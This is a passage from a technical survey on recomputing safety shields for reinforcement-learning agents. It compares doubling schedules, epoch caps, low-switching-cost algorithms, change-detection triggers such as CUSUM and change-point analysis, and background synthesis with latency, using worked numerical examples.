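Suppose an action's true risk is 25%, the limit is 20%, and 80 of its first 400 tries have gone badly. A point-estimate shield that uses observed frequencies permits the action, because the observed risk of 20% does not exceed the limit. Under doubling, the agent may take the action another 400 times before the next recomputation, and about 100 of those tries would go badly.

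If the program instead recomputes the shield after every try, it makes at most 16 further tries on average, with at most four bad outcomes on average. The number of bad outcomes minus 20% of the number of tries starts at zero and rises by an average of 0.05 per try. The shield blocks the action as soon as this difference is positive, when it is at most 0.8, so the expected number of tries is at most 0.8/0.05 = 16. The shrinking factor does almost as well, because at step 1,000,000 it allows only two tries of this action per epoch.

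Shields that wrongly block an action benefit much less, because only random moves that bypass the shield add to a blocked action's count. At the earlier rate of 12.5 tries per 1,000 episodes, doubling can keep the action blocked for 768 tries, or about 61,000 episodes, after the data would justify permitting it. A growth factor of 1.1 cuts this delay to about 6,000 episodes. Another pair may trigger a recomputation sooner. Neither growth factor shortens the wait for the first 770 visits.

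Frequent recomputation also makes a point-estimate shield more likely to block a safe action permanently. A shrinking factor therefore seems most useful when the agent still explores blocked actions and the main danger is that the shield allows unsafe ones.

### Capping the length of an epoch

Another way to recompute more often is to limit how long an epoch may last, regardless of the counts. Ouyang, Nayyar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes*, end an epoch when a count has doubled or the epoch is one step longer than the previous one. Conservative UCRL2 uses the same cap.

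The algorithm is a form of Thompson sampling. At the start of each epoch, it draws one model at random, with more plausible models more likely to be drawn, and then follows the best policy for that model. The regret proof compares the drawn model with the true one using only the data available when the epoch starts, so it also requires a limit on the epoch's length that is known in advance.

If no count doubles, each epoch is one step longer than the last, so n epochs take at least about n²/2 steps. Doublings can interrupt this growth, but there are at most about SA log T of them. Combining the two facts limits the number of epochs to

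√(2SAT log T).

Ouyang and colleagues ran 500 simulations of 100,000 steps on a six-state RiverSwim and on random environments with six states and two actions. At this size, the cap forces at least about 450 epochs and the formula allows up to 5,300, while the doubling rule alone produces at most about 190. In both tests, the capped algorithm had lower regret than UCRL2 and than a Thompson sampling algorithm that used only doubling. The researchers attribute its advantage over the doubling-only algorithm in RiverSwim to the cap. Another algorithm, which drew a new model whenever it returned to a chosen state, did slightly better than the capped one in RiverSwim when that state was well chosen.

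Such a cap would limit the age of the data behind a shield. Over a million steps, no epoch could last longer than about 1,400 steps, or 14 episodes of 100 steps. This would help with the uneven learning that makes fixed intervals too slow, but not when the environment changes, because old observations would still dominate the estimates.

Thompson sampling also shows how recomputing too often can harm exploration. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes a chain in which the agent learns something useful only by going N steps left or right. An agent that draws a new model at every step keeps changing direction. If each draw is equally likely to send it left or right and N = 20, its chance of reaching either end in 20 steps is about one in 500,000. A shield is computed without random draws, so it doesn't fail in exactly this way, but a changing shield can still stop the agent partway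 through a plan.

### Waiting before an update

The opposite modification is to keep the old policy for a while after a trigger. Lattimore and Hutter (2012), in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, change UCRL2's schedule so that the agent follows its current policy for H more steps before each update. In their setting, each later reward counts for less by a discount factor γ. The delay is

H = (1/(1 − γ)) · log(8S / (ε(1 − γ))),

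where ε is the shortfall in value they are willing to tolerate. With γ = 0.99, 400 states and ε = 0.1, it comes to about 1,500 steps.

The delay simplifies the proof. At any step outside a waiting period, the current policy stays in force for at least H more steps. Rewards after that are discounted so heavily that they change the value by less than ε/2. The proof can therefore treat the policy as if it never changed, and count all the waiting steps as potentially bad.

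Their trigger resembles doubling, but it stops firing once every pair has enough visits for the chosen accuracy. In the example, it causes at most about 430,000 updates however long the agent runs, so the waiting periods add up to at most about 650 million steps. Their bound on the number of steps with a shortfall above ε has a main term of about 160 billion before logarithmic factors, so the delays hardly affect the result.

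Adding the same delay to a shield would not make a mid-run changeover safe, because the agent can still take a risky step just before the delay ends and then lose its escape route. Lattimore and Hutter can treat the reward from steps near a change as lost, but a shield has to protect the agent during those steps.

### How few policy changes are enough

Sometimes the number of changes matters more than the computing time. *Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost* (Bai, Xie and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of medical treatment, where experts may have to approve every new policy. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to offline reinforcement learning theory, notes that infrequent changes suit applications where each policy needs a safety check before use. The same would apply to a shield that engineers must certify before deployment.

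Bai and colleagues distinguish global from local switching cost. The global cost is the number of times the policy changes. The local cost is the number of pairs of state and episode step at which the chosen action differs, summed over all changes. For shields, the global cost would correspond to the number of replacements, and the local cost to the number of entries that change.

Their algorithm updates the policy at every visit to a pair until the pair has about 10H² visits, where H is now the number of steps in an episode. After that, it updates only when the count has grown by a factor of 1 + 1/(2H(H + 1)). Its regret bound matches that of a version that updates after every episode, but its local switching cost grows only as H³SA log K for K episodes.

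The savings can take a long time to appear. With 100 steps per episode, the first phase lasts 100,000 visits. The algorithm counts visits separately for each step of the episode, so a pair gains at most one visit per episode. A run of 10,000 episodes would therefore never leave the first phase.

More recent algorithms use somewhat larger steps or need less data. *Variance-Aware Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Bounds for Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xue and Zheng, 2026) divides the visits to each state-action pair into stages that grow by a factor of about 1 + 1/H, which limits the local switching cost to the order of H²SA log T. If the best actions are clearly better than the rest, inferior actions add an amount to this cost that hardly grows with the length of training.

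*Regret-Optimal Q-Learning with Low Cost for Single-Agent and Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zheng and Xue, 2025) presents an algorithm that changes its policy only a logarithmic number of times and achieves near-optimal regret after about SAH¹⁰ steps, whereas an earlier algorithm needed about S⁶A⁴H²⁸. Even SAH¹⁰ is ten billion steps per state-action pair when episodes last only ten steps (H = 10).

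These growth factors are much closer to 1 than UCRL2's because the algorithms use forms of Q-learning, which gradually passes information back through an episode. A shield's backward computation covers the whole horizon each time, so it should not need such small factors.

Far fewer changes are possible in principle. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with loglog(T) Switching Cost* (Qiao, Yin and colleagues, 2022) proves limits on the regret achievable with a given number of global changes. The table omits constant factors and, for regret, everything except its growth with T.

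| Policy changes | Best guaranteed growth of regret | Value at T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| HSA log log T | √T | 1,000 |
| HSA | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Fewer than the order of HSA | in proportion to T | 1,000,000 |

At 100,000 steps, log T is about 11.5 and log log T is about 2.4. The lower limits on policy changes exist because learning an MDP can be as hard as choosing among about HSA separate options, and the agent may need a different policy to try each one. With only on the order of HSA policy changes, the algorithm explores first and then keeps one policy for the rest of training, which is why its regret is higher.

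To reach √T, the algorithm works in stages whose lengths it fixes in advance. For 10,000 episodes, the stages last about 200, 2,000, 6,300 and a final 1,500 episodes. After each stage, it eliminates every policy that the data show to be worse than the best. There are A^(HS) possible policies, and the algorithm has to evaluate the remaining ones one by one, so it is practical only for tiny problems.

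*Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2022) gives a computationally efficient algorithm that also fixes its update times before training. For near-optimal regret over K episodes of H steps each, it needs on the order of H + log₂ log₂ K batches of episodes. For 10,000 episodes of 100 steps, this is about 104 batches if the constant is 1. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) points out that doubling schedules reduce the number of policy changes but not the number of batches, because the program has to monitor the data continuously to know when to update.

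These results do not give a usable minimum for shields. They allow the transition probabilities to differ at every step of an episode, so with 400 states, four actions and 100 steps, HSA is 160,000, far more than the 10,000 episodes in the running example. They also assume that the learner may try any action, whereas a robust shield confines the agent to the few actions already known to be safe. Long epochs prolong this confinement, which leaves little new data for computing the next shield.

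## Recomputing when the estimates or the environment change

The schedules so far count episodes, steps or visits, which increase whether new observations confirm or contradict the shield's model. A change trigger instead depends on what the observations contain. Some triggers check whether the estimates have changed enough since the last resynthesis to alter the shield. Others check whether the environment still behaves as it did when the agent collected the data.

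### Interval width

A width trigger starts a resynthesis when some interval has become much narrower than the one used to compute the current shield. With Hoeffding intervals, this is equivalent to a visit-count rule. The margin is proportional to 1/√N, so it shrinks to c times its old value exactly when the count has grown by a factor of 1/c². Waiting for the margin to narrow by 29% is the same as the doubling rule, and waiting for it to halve takes four times as many visits. The default intervals of Brorholt and colleagues also depend only on the count, but their width halves after a little over twice as many visits.

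The equivalence fails for intervals whose width depends on the outcomes. Bernstein-type intervals are an example, because they are narrower for rare events. A standard form has the margin

sqrt(2 · p(1 − p) · ln(3/δ) / N) + 3 · ln(3/δ) / N,

where p is the observed frequency. Suppose an action has had no bad outcome in 1,000 visits. With the error chance of 0.0001 used earlier, the margin is 3.1 percentage points, and another 1,000 harmless visits would halve it. If 20 of the next 100 visits go badly instead, the margin grows to 4.6 points. A trigger that reacts to widening as well as narrowing can fire at this point, whereas the doubling rule would wait for another 900 visits.

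The test requires evaluating one formula per visit. With Hoeffding intervals, it cannot detect a change in the environment, because the interval keeps narrowing no matter how wrong the estimate has become.

### Movement of the estimates

A program can decide when to recompute the shield by measuring how much the estimates have changed. Each time it recomputes the shield, it stores a copy of the estimated transition probabilities. After each visit to a state-action pair, it computes the total variation distance between the pair's current and stored estimates, which is half the sum of the absolute differences over all next states. It recomputes the shield when this distance exceeds a threshold ε for any pair. Because the program compares against the stored copy and not the previous estimate, many small changes in the same direction add up.

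The choice of ε depends on how strongly such a movement can affect a safety probability. Suppose no pair has moved by more than ε:

1. With no steps left, the old and new safety probabilities are the same.
2. Suppose that with k − 1 steps left, they differ by at most d in every state. Replacing an action's old next-state distribution with the new one changes its average by at most ε, because safety probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Replacing the old values of the next states with the new ones changes it by at most d.
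3. The difference therefore grows by at most ε in each round, and after h rounds it is at most hε.

With a horizon of 100 steps, keeping every safety probability within one percentage point requires an ε of 0.0001, which is far too strict for most state-action pairs. The bound falls to mε if at most m of the agent's steps within the horizon can use actions whose transition probabilities have changed. For example, if a drone crosses a windy cell once per run, a change of one percentage point in that cell's transition probabilities changes the risk by at most one point. *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Ortner, Gajane and Auer, 2019) proves a similar bound for the best long-run average reward, with a measure of how much the starting state matters in place of the horizon.

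The trigger needs only one pass over an action's possible next states per visit, but it works poorly when the visit count is very small or very large. With fewer than about 50 visits, a single surprising observation can move an estimate by more than two percentage points, so a two-point threshold causes many resyntheses early in training. After 10,000 visits, new observations hardly move the estimate. In the earlier example, the drone's risk of hitting the wall rises from 5% to 30% after 10,000 flights. The pooled estimate then takes about 870 more flights to move by two points, and the drone hits the wall in about 260 of them. The shield recomputed at that point still permits the action, because the pooled estimate of 7% is below the 10% limit.

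Under a robust shield, the trigger can also fail to fire when the intervals narrow. An action's observed risk may stay at 12% while its upper bound falls from 25% to below the limit of 20%. The estimate has not moved, so the program never recomputes the shield and the action stays blocked. A robust version of the trigger has to compare the old and new intervals. The bound of hε still holds if every distribution that one set of intervals allows lies within ε of a distribution that the other allows.

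### Permissions that could flip

The size of a change in the estimates is a poor guide to whether the shield will change. If an action's risk is 2% and the limit is 20%, the shield still permits the action after its risk doubles, but a tiny increase can block an action whose risk is just under the limit. A verdict trigger therefore starts a resynthesis only when some action could change from permitted to blocked or vice versa.

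A cheap version records at each synthesis how close any action came to the limit. If the closest was two points away, no permission can change until hε reaches two points. With 100 steps, that happens as soon as some pair moves by 0.0002, so the cheap test rules out very little. A more exact version reuses the previous computation:

1. At each synthesis, the program stores the safety probability V(s,k) of every state for every number of remaining steps.
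2. When the estimate for an action changes, it recomputes that action's value for each k from the stored values of the next states.
3. If the final value crosses the limit, the action's own permission flips and the program recomputes the shield.
4. If the action's new values change any V(s,k), the program repeats the check for the actions that can lead to s. Otherwise it stops, since no other value can have changed.

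In an environment with 1,600 pairs and a horizon of 100, a check that stops immediately takes 100 sums, compared with 160,000 for a full synthesis. In the worst case, the safest action changes in a state that many routes pass through, and the check spreads through the whole model and takes as much computation as a full synthesis. The program must also monitor states that use the fallback, because a change in the order of the actions matters there even if no action crosses the limit.

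Software engineers face the same computational burden when they verify systems that change while running. Filieri, Ghezzi and Tamburrelli warn in *Run-Time Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (2011) that ordinary verification tools may not be directly usable at run time. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues propose incremental methods in *Incremental Runtime Verification of Probabilistic Systems* (2012) and build them into the verification program PRISM.

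An exact check makes the shield respond at the right moment. If the bad outcomes of the earlier action with an observed risk of 12% lead directly to an unsafe state, the trigger fires after 990 visits when the check uses the averaged intervals that hold at every visit count. Doubling might wait until 1,978. A robust shield needs intervals that hold at every visit count here because the program uses the data to decide when to resynthesize.

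When an action's estimated risk is close to the limit, the shield may switch between permitting and blocking it every few observations. *Safe Event-triggered Gaussian Process Learning for Barrier-Constrained Control* (2024) offers a remedy from control research. It studies a controller that must keep a system within safe bounds while learning part of the system's dynamics. An update starts when a measure of uncertainty reaches one level, and each update brings it down to a lower level. The gap between the two levels guarantees a minimum time between updates. A shield could similarly block an action once its estimated risk exceeds 20% and permit it again only when the estimate falls below 18%.

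Control methods also try to act before a limit is reached. *Feedback Linearization based on Gaussian Processes with event-triggered Online Learning* (2019) adds training data only when the model's uncertainty threatens stability, because updating at fixed intervals may add unnecessary measurements. *Event-triggered Control and Online Learning for Networked Systems under Computational Delays* (2026) bases the decision to update on a forecast of the system's behavior, because updates take time to compute.

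### Event-triggered updates in reinforcement learning

Model-based reinforcement learning trains a policy partly on experience simulated by a learned model, which raises a similar question of when to update that model. In *When to Update Your Model*, Ji, Luo and colleagues (2022) argue that training the model too often, on data that hardly differ from the old, wastes computation and risks overfitting. They also argue that training it too rarely lets so much unfamiliar data build up that the model changes drastically, which can make the policy worse. They prove that the next policy performs at least as well as the last if the model's error falls enough and the model does not change too much, as measured by total variation.

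The new model does not exist until the program trains it, so the program cannot measure its movement in advance. Their algorithm, CMLO, estimates it from the new data and starts training when

(volume of states explored so far, with the new data / volume without them) × average prediction error on the new data ≥ α.

If the new data make the explored region 1.5 times as large and the average error is 2, the product is 3. The program trains the model if the threshold α is 3 or less.

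Ji and colleagues tested this trigger on simulated robots. On two of them, a running cheetah and a four-legged "ant", they compared it with fixed intervals of 100 to 500 steps, averaging the results over five runs. The trigger led to higher rewards with fewer training rounds. The time between rounds grew as the model improved, much as it does under the doubling rule. But the threshold needed tuning for each environment, so the comparison is between a tuned trigger and a few untuned intervals. In *How to Fine-tune the Model*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) also criticize the dependence on a fixed threshold. Their algorithm, USB-PO, instead adjusts the size of each model update during training.

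None of these experiments included a shield, and the trigger would need changes to suit one. It uses the raw prediction error, which stays high in a random environment even if the model is perfect. For example, if a drone has a 30% chance of being blown sideways, no model can predict the outcome of each flight. A shield's trigger should instead compare observed frequencies with the model's probabilities. Overfitting is also less of a concern for a shield, because the program only updates counts and doesn't retrain a neural network.

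### Signs that the environment has changed

The tests described so far treat all observations as evidence about one fixed environment. To detect a change, a program must compare recent observations with older ones. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* proposes two tests that do this but evaluates neither. All of its experiments recomputed the traffic-light shields on a fixed schedule.

One option is to test statistically, for each pair of state and action, whether recent transitions fit the probabilities in the current model. At a busy junction, there are too few data for this. The traffic model described earlier grew to 8,640 states with two actions in each, but the program records only 500 transitions between updates. Testing many pairs also produces many false alarms. If each of 1,600 tests has a 1% chance of a false alarm, there will be about 16 in every round.

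The other proposal is to monitor the average number of cars waiting in each lane, using CUSUM. This method, short for "cumulative sum", goes back to the statistician E. S. Page in 1954. It adds up small deviations until together they are too large to be chance:

1. Estimate the normal mean μ from an initial set of observations, and set the sum S to 0.
2. After each new observation x, replace S with max(0, S + x − μ − k). The allowance k makes S tend to fall while nothing has changed.
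3. Raise an alarm when S exceeds a threshold b.
4. After an alarm, estimate μ again from new observations and reset S.

Suppose a lane normally has four waiting cars, k is 1 and b is 10. If the next six counts are 4, 7, 8, 3, 9 and 10, then S becomes 0, 2, 5, 3, 7 and 12, and the alarm sounds at the sixth count, although no single count adds more than 5 to S. Because S cannot fall below zero, a long quiet period does not delay a later alarm. A second sum with the signs reversed detects a fall in the mean, which matters when a shield has become too strict.

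For outcomes such as crashes, the best-known version adds to the sum the logarithm of the outcome's probability after the change divided by its probability before. If the crash risk rises from 5% to 30%, each crash adds ln(0.30/0.05) = 1.79, and each safe flight subtracts 0.31. On average, the sum falls by 0.20 per flight in the old wind and rises by 0.32 per flight in the new wind.

Raising the threshold b reduces false alarms but delays real ones. With these weights, the average time to a false alarm is at least e^b observations, while the delay after a real change grows only in proportion to b. Raising b by 2.3 makes this lower bound ten times as large and delays a real alarm by about seven flights. This calculation assumes independent observations and a correct baseline. Neither assumption holds well for queue lengths, because a long queue tends to stay long for a while and μ is an estimate.

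A new shield can also set off the alarm. If the shield shortens the queues, their average length changes even though the traffic has not, so the program should set a new baseline after each resynthesis as well as after each alarm. Tests on single state-action pairs avoid this problem because transition probabilities do not depend on the policy, but they can detect changes only where the agent goes. If the wind drops beside a wall that the drone may no longer approach, the tests will miss the change because the drone collects no data there.

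Engineers who study event-triggered learning often test a model by comparing its predictions with observed behaviour. In *Event-triggered Learning for Resource-efficient Networked Control* (2018), a device sends a measurement only when the shared model's prediction is too far off. The program computes how long the intervals between messages should be if the model is right, and learns a new model when the observed intervals differ too much. The most direct equivalent for a shield would be to compare the number of accidents with the number the model predicts, but accidents should be too rare for a quick test, and near misses would provide more data.

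*Event-triggered Pulse Control with Model Learning (if Necessary)* (2019) points out that chance can fire such a trigger even if the model is perfect. *Hierarchical Event-triggered Learning for Cyclically Excited Systems* (2019) therefore waits until the evidence has stayed strong for a minimum time. It also advises against relearning before the change is complete, because data collected during the transition would be out of date once it ends. A shield cannot leave the agent unprotected during this wait, but it can block suspicious actions at the first alarm and update its estimates later.

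### Locating the change

After an alarm, the program must determine which observations are still valid. *Interval Change-Point Detection for Runtime Probabilistic Model Checking* (Zhao, Calinescu and colleagues, 2020) gives a method that detects a change, estimates when it happened and produces new intervals. The paper applies the method to interval Markov chains, which are interval MDPs without a choice of actions.

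The method starts with a range for the unknown probability, such as 0.2 to 0.4, and a range for the weight of this prior belief, counted in observations, such as 10 to 300. While the observed frequency stays between 0.2 and 0.4, both bounds use the weight of 300, and the interval narrows with each observation. If the frequency rises above 0.4, the upper bound switches to the weight of 10 and follows the data quickly, while the lower bound still moves slowly. The interval then widens, which triggers the full analysis. Checking the width takes the same short time at every step.

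For each possible change point, the analysis computes how likely the observations are if the probability before and after that point equals the frequency observed in each period. It then randomly samples a set of plausible change points and uses their average as the estimate. The program derives a new starting interval from the data after these points and re-estimates the probability from the change onwards.

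The researchers tested the method on nine simulated sequences:

| True probability | Time of change (observation) | Alarm | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, then 0.7 | 500 | 690 | 504 |
| 0.3, then 0.5 | 500 | 976 | 492 |
| 0.3, then 0.4 | 500 | none | – |
| 0.3, then 0.7, then 0.3 | 500 and 900 | 623 and 1,358 | 499 and 896 |
| 0.3, then 0.7, then 0.3 | 500 and 600 | none | – |
| Rising from 0.3 to 0.7 | 500 to 600 | 750 | 544 |
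| Rising from 0.3 to 0.7 | 500 to 900 | 1,003 | 651 |
| 0.3, then 0.7 | 100 | 131 | 93 |
| 0.3 throughout | – | none | – |

The estimated times of sudden changes are accurate, but the alarms come late. The first and fourth sequences begin with the same change, but the alarm came 190 observations after it in the first and 123 in the fourth, so a single run gives only a rough idea of the delay.

Most of the delay comes from the old data. The trigger fires when the frequency over all observations leaves the starting range. If the probability changes from a to b after N observations and the upper end of the range is u, this takes about

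N · (u − a) / (b − u)

further observations. For a rise from 0.3 to 0.7, the formula gives 33 after 100 observations and 167 after 500, close to the results in the table. After 10,000 observations it would give more than 3,300. A trigger of this kind becomes slower the longer the environment has been stable.

Zhao and colleagues found that the method could detect the small rise from 0.3 to 0.4 once it used only the latest 500 observations. It did so at observation 924. Narrower starting ranges let it detect the start of the brief change between observations 500 and 600, but not the return to normal. With both adjustments, it raised four false alarms in the sequence that never changed. Each full analysis took less than a second, so computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle.

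In another simulation, an underwater vehicle's sensor slowed from six readings per second to two after 300 seconds. The program raised an alarm at 358 seconds and estimated that the change had occurred at 299 seconds. Verification with the corrected rate showed that the vehicle no longer took enough readings per metre, so its controller had to choose other sensors. Because the program had estimated when the fault began, it could also send the vehicle back to the stretch it had surveyed badly. A shield cannot make up for a detection delay in this way if the delay has already caused a crash.

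A robust shield should not use the new intervals without further checks. The method uses the observations made after the change twice, first to derive the new starting interval and then to update it, so the result may be narrower than the data justify.

### Forgetting after an alarm

An alarm does little good if the program then recomputes the shield from all the data. Suppose an alarm sounds after 50 flights in the new wind, 15 of which hit the wall. Over these and the 10,000 earlier flights, the observed risk is 5.1%, which is below a limit of 10%, so every type of shield still permits the action.

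If the program discards the old flights, the point estimate becomes 30% and a point-estimate shield blocks the action. A robust shield also blocks it because the upper bound is above 60%. An optimistic shield still permits it because 50 flights are too few to raise the lower bound above zero. It needs about 124 flights in the new wind before it blocks the action, or about 3,800 if the program keeps the old data.

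If a robust shield uses Hoeffding intervals, discarding data after a false alarm can reduce reward more than a slow recomputation schedule does. Such a shield needs about 2,000 visits to permit an action with an observed risk of 5% under a limit of 10%. After the program discards its 10,000 visits, it has to collect 2,000 again, but the agent can now take the action only in the random moves that bypass the shield. At the earlier rate of 12.5 tries per 1,000 episodes, this takes about 160,000 episodes.

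The program can discard only the data that the change affects. If one bridge has become slippery, the counts for the rest of the map are still valid. But a change of wind affects every exposed cell, and if the program waited for a separate alarm in each one, the drone would face the same danger repeatedly. The designer therefore has to decide in advance which pairs share a cause of change.

Discounting is a milder option that suits point-estimate shields. If the program multiplies the old counts by 0.01, the 10,000 flights count as 100, with five hits. Adding the 50 flights in the new wind gives an estimated risk of 20/150, or 13%, and the shield blocks the action. If the alarm had been false, the estimate would have stayed near 5%. A robust shield benefits much less from discounting. With only 150 effective flights, its margin is about 18 points, so it blocks the action whether the alarm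 is true or false.

Relearning takes time even when the alarm is correct. In the simulations of *Parameter Filter-based Event-triggered Learning* (2022), a program kept its model fixed until the data showed a significant error, then ran an experiment to learn a new one. The new model was accurate, but a continuously updated model had a lower average error over the whole run because the event-triggered program kept using its old model during the experiment. A good new model is more useful the longer it is until the next change.

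### Scheduled restarts

A program can avoid alarms altogether by discarding all its data at set times. Ortner and colleagues use this approach in variation-aware UCRL, a version of UCRL2 for environments that change suddenly or gradually. They define the variation in the transition probabilities as

V = Σ max ‖pₜ₊₁(·|s,a) − pₜ(·|s,a)‖₁,

where the maximum is over all states and actions and the sum is over all time steps. The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences over the next states. For the drone, moving 25 percentage points of probability from "safe" to "crash" gives a variation of 0.5. The researchers define a similar quantity for rewards and add the two.

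The algorithm runs in phases, and phase i lasts i²/V² steps, rounded up, where V is now the combined variation. Within each phase it uses the doubling rule, and at the end of the phase it discards its data and starts again. It also adds the variation expected within the phase to every confidence margin. With high probability, the regret after T steps is at most proportional to V^(1/3) · T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the size of the problem. No algorithm can improve on this dependence on V and T.

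Jaksch and colleagues had earlier proved a similar result for restarts based on the number of changes. That number is a poor measure of slow drift, because the probabilities change a little at every step and the count is high even if the total variation is small.

The restarts cannot miss a change or raise a false alarm, but the variation has to be known in advance. They also work poorly with a robust shield. With V = 0.5 and a million steps, there are about 91 phases, the last of which lasts about 33,000 steps. Spread evenly over 1,600 pairs, those steps give each pair about 21 visits. The minimum calculated earlier for actions that can lead directly to an unsafe state was 124, so the shield would be in the fallback much of the time.

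The wider margins are more useful for shields. Ortner and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the widened set contains the true model at every step of the phase. A robust shield computed from this set would therefore stay safe while the environment drifts, without needing an alarm. If the variation within a phase is at most 0.02, no single probability moves by more than one percentage point. An action's upper bound would then rise from 7.2% to 8.2%, and the action would stay permitted under a limit of 10%. Covering the sudden change of wind, however, would require widening the margin by another 25 percentage points, and the shield would block the action from the start.

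### Broken assumptions

Some changes can be detected from a single observation, because it shows something the designer assumed could never happen. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* recomputes the shield only in this case. Its shields don't use probabilities. The designer uses a logical language called GR(1) to write down assumptions about the environment and the guarantees that the agent must meet. A program then computes which actions keep all the guarantees achievable.

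In the example of a mine pump, the pump must run after the water gets high and must stay off after methane appears, since it could cause an explosion. The designer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, the two guarantees conflict and the old shield has no valid answer. The program then does the following:

1. A monitor detects the broken assumption and pauses the agent.
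2. A learning program weakens the assumptions just enough to allow what happened.
3. A synthesis program checks whether the agent can still meet all the guarantees.
4. If not, it produces a strategy by which the environment could force a failure, and the learning program uses this strategy to weaken the guarantees.
5. The synthesis program computes a new shield, and the agent continues.

For the mine pump, the repaired rule requires pumping after high water only if there is no methane. The researchers trained agents for 200,000 steps while the original assumption held, then tested them in an environment that violated it. For the learning agents, the table gives averages over ten runs. Success means meeting the repaired guarantees.

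| Controller in the changed environment | Reward | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller from the original rules | −821 | 0% |
| Fixed controller from the repaired rules | −1,018 | 100% |
| Learning agent without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| Learning agent with the original shield | −747 | 0% |
| Learning agent with the adaptive shield | −765 | 100% |

The original shield allowed whatever action the agent chose when the shield's rules conflicted. It never succeeded, while the adaptive shield always did, with almost no loss of reward. Two other learning methods, which penalize violations during training but do not block actions, met the rules in training but failed in 99% of the tests.

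The second experiment used the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers before its oxygen runs out. The shield assumed that oxygen falls by one unit per step, but in the tests it fell twice as fast from level 48 downwards. The repair dropped the goals of reaching divers at some depths and kept the rule that oxygen must never run out. Agents with the original shield nearly always ran out of oxygen. Agents with the adaptive shield never did, and they scored 59 on average, compared with 76 for agents whose shield used the repaired rules from the beginning. Each average comes from five runs, with standard errors of 20 and 14, so the difference may be due to chance.

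A violated assumption is much clearer evidence than a shift in frequencies, and false alarms can come only from faulty sensors or a wrong translation of the sensor data into logic. However, the monitor detects the violation only after it happens, so the old shield gives no guarantee at the step that breaks the assumption. Pausing to compute a new shield is safe only if the environment stays unchanged in the meantime, and the loop of repair and synthesis can be slow for large specifications. Some assumptions, such as that methane will eventually clear for two steps in a row, cannot be disproved in any finite time, so the monitor can only warn that the wait has been unusually long.

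The same kind of trigger works for an MDP shield whose designer has supplied the graph of possible transitions. If the drone lands in a cell that it cannot reach according to the graph, the program should add the transition and recompute the shield at once, regardless of the visit counts. If the risk of a crash rises from 5% to 30%, the graph is still correct because a crash was already possible, so only a statistical test can detect the change.

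## Computing the new shield in the background

Even with a well-timed trigger, the old shield stays in force until the program has computed a new one. The synthesis latency is the time between freezing the data for a new shield and putting that shield into effect. Brorholt and colleagues avoid the problem by pausing training during each computation. That works in a simulator, but cars keep arriving at a real junction, and a drone can't always hold still in the air. When the agent can't pause, the program has to compute the new shield in the background while the agent keeps acting under the old one.

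### Freezing, computing and swapping

The arrangement needs two processes that run side by side, one for the agent and one for the synthesis:

1. When the schedule calls for a new shield, the program copies all the visit counts. This copy stays frozen until the synthesis ends.
2. The second process estimates the transition probabilities from the copy and computes a shield.
3. Meanwhile, the agent acts under the old shield, and the program adds new observations to the live counts.
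4. When the synthesis ends, the program checks the result.
5. The program replaces the old shield with the new one. It keeps the frozen counts, because the doubling rule and most change triggers compare later data with them.

With 1,600 state-action pairs and a few possible next states for each, the copy has only a few thousand numbers and takes almost no time to make. Without the copy, the counts would change between rounds of the backward computation, and the shield would mix estimates from different moments. The second process might also read N(s,a) after an update and N(s,a,s') before it, and get probabilities that do not add up to 1.

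Hester, Quinlan and Stone (2011), in *A Real-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Robot Control*, use a similar arrangement for agents without shields. Their program acts, updates the model and plans in three separate threads, which run at the same time. The model thread copies the model, adds the new observations to the copy and then replaces the original with it. The other threads wait only during the replacement, so the agent can keep acting while the copy is updated.

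Their planning thread changes the policy one state at a time. For a shield, the program should instead finish the whole new shield and then replace the old one in a single operation, because a mixture of old and new entries may permit a risky step without permitting the escape that made it acceptable.

### How old the new shield is on arrival

The agent keeps collecting data during synthesis, so a new shield is already out of date when it takes effect. Suppose the program freezes the counts every 10 minutes and each synthesis takes 2 minutes. A new shield takes effect when its data are 2 minutes old and stays in force until they are 12 minutes old. If the agent paused during each synthesis, the data would be at most 10 minutes behind. In general, with an interval u between freezes and a latency L, the age of the data ranges from L to u + L.

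If the program counts the 10 minutes from each swap instead of each freeze, the latency is added twice to the maximum age of the data. The next freeze then comes 12 minutes after the last one, and the data are 14 minutes old by the time the next shield arrives.

A single background process updates the shield most often when it starts each synthesis as soon as the last one ends. If each synthesis takes time L, the data behind the shield in use is then between L and 2L old. More processors could run overlapping syntheses and bring the maximum age closer to L, but only faster synthesis can bring the age below L.

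Under the doubling rule, latency matters most for actions the agent has only just begun to take. Suppose the current shield used 10 visits to an action, and the agent now takes it 60 times during each synthesis. The rule triggers at 20 visits, and the new shield takes effect at 80. By then the old Hoeffding margin is 2.8 times as wide as one computed from all 80 visits, whereas without latency this ratio would stay below about 1.4. The new shield uses only 20 visits, so its margin is still twice as wide as necessary, and the next synthesis is due at once. If the current shield had instead used 1,000 visits, the same 60 extra visits would raise the worst-case excess width only from 41% to 44%.

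### Measured synthesis times

*Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* reports how long its traffic-light shields took to compute for different cut-offs, which cap the recorded queue lengths. The table adds the number of states, which follows from four queues and two possible commands.

| Cut-off | States | MDP shield | Game-based shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,250 | 0.063 s | 1.5 s |
| 6 | 4,802 | 0.079 s | 14.3 s |
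| 8 | 13,122 | 0.124 s | 377 s |
| 9 | 20,000 | 0.158 s | 632 s |
| 10 | 29,282 | 0.224 s | over 900 s |
| 20 | 388,962 | 3.0 s | over 900 s |
| 30 | 1,847,042 | 15.5 s | over 900 s |

The MDP method assumes that the junction's controller picks commands with certain probabilities. The game-based method, from earlier work, treats the controller as an opponent that may pick the worst possible commands, so the method has to improve two strategies in turn. The two methods produced shields that performed equally well.

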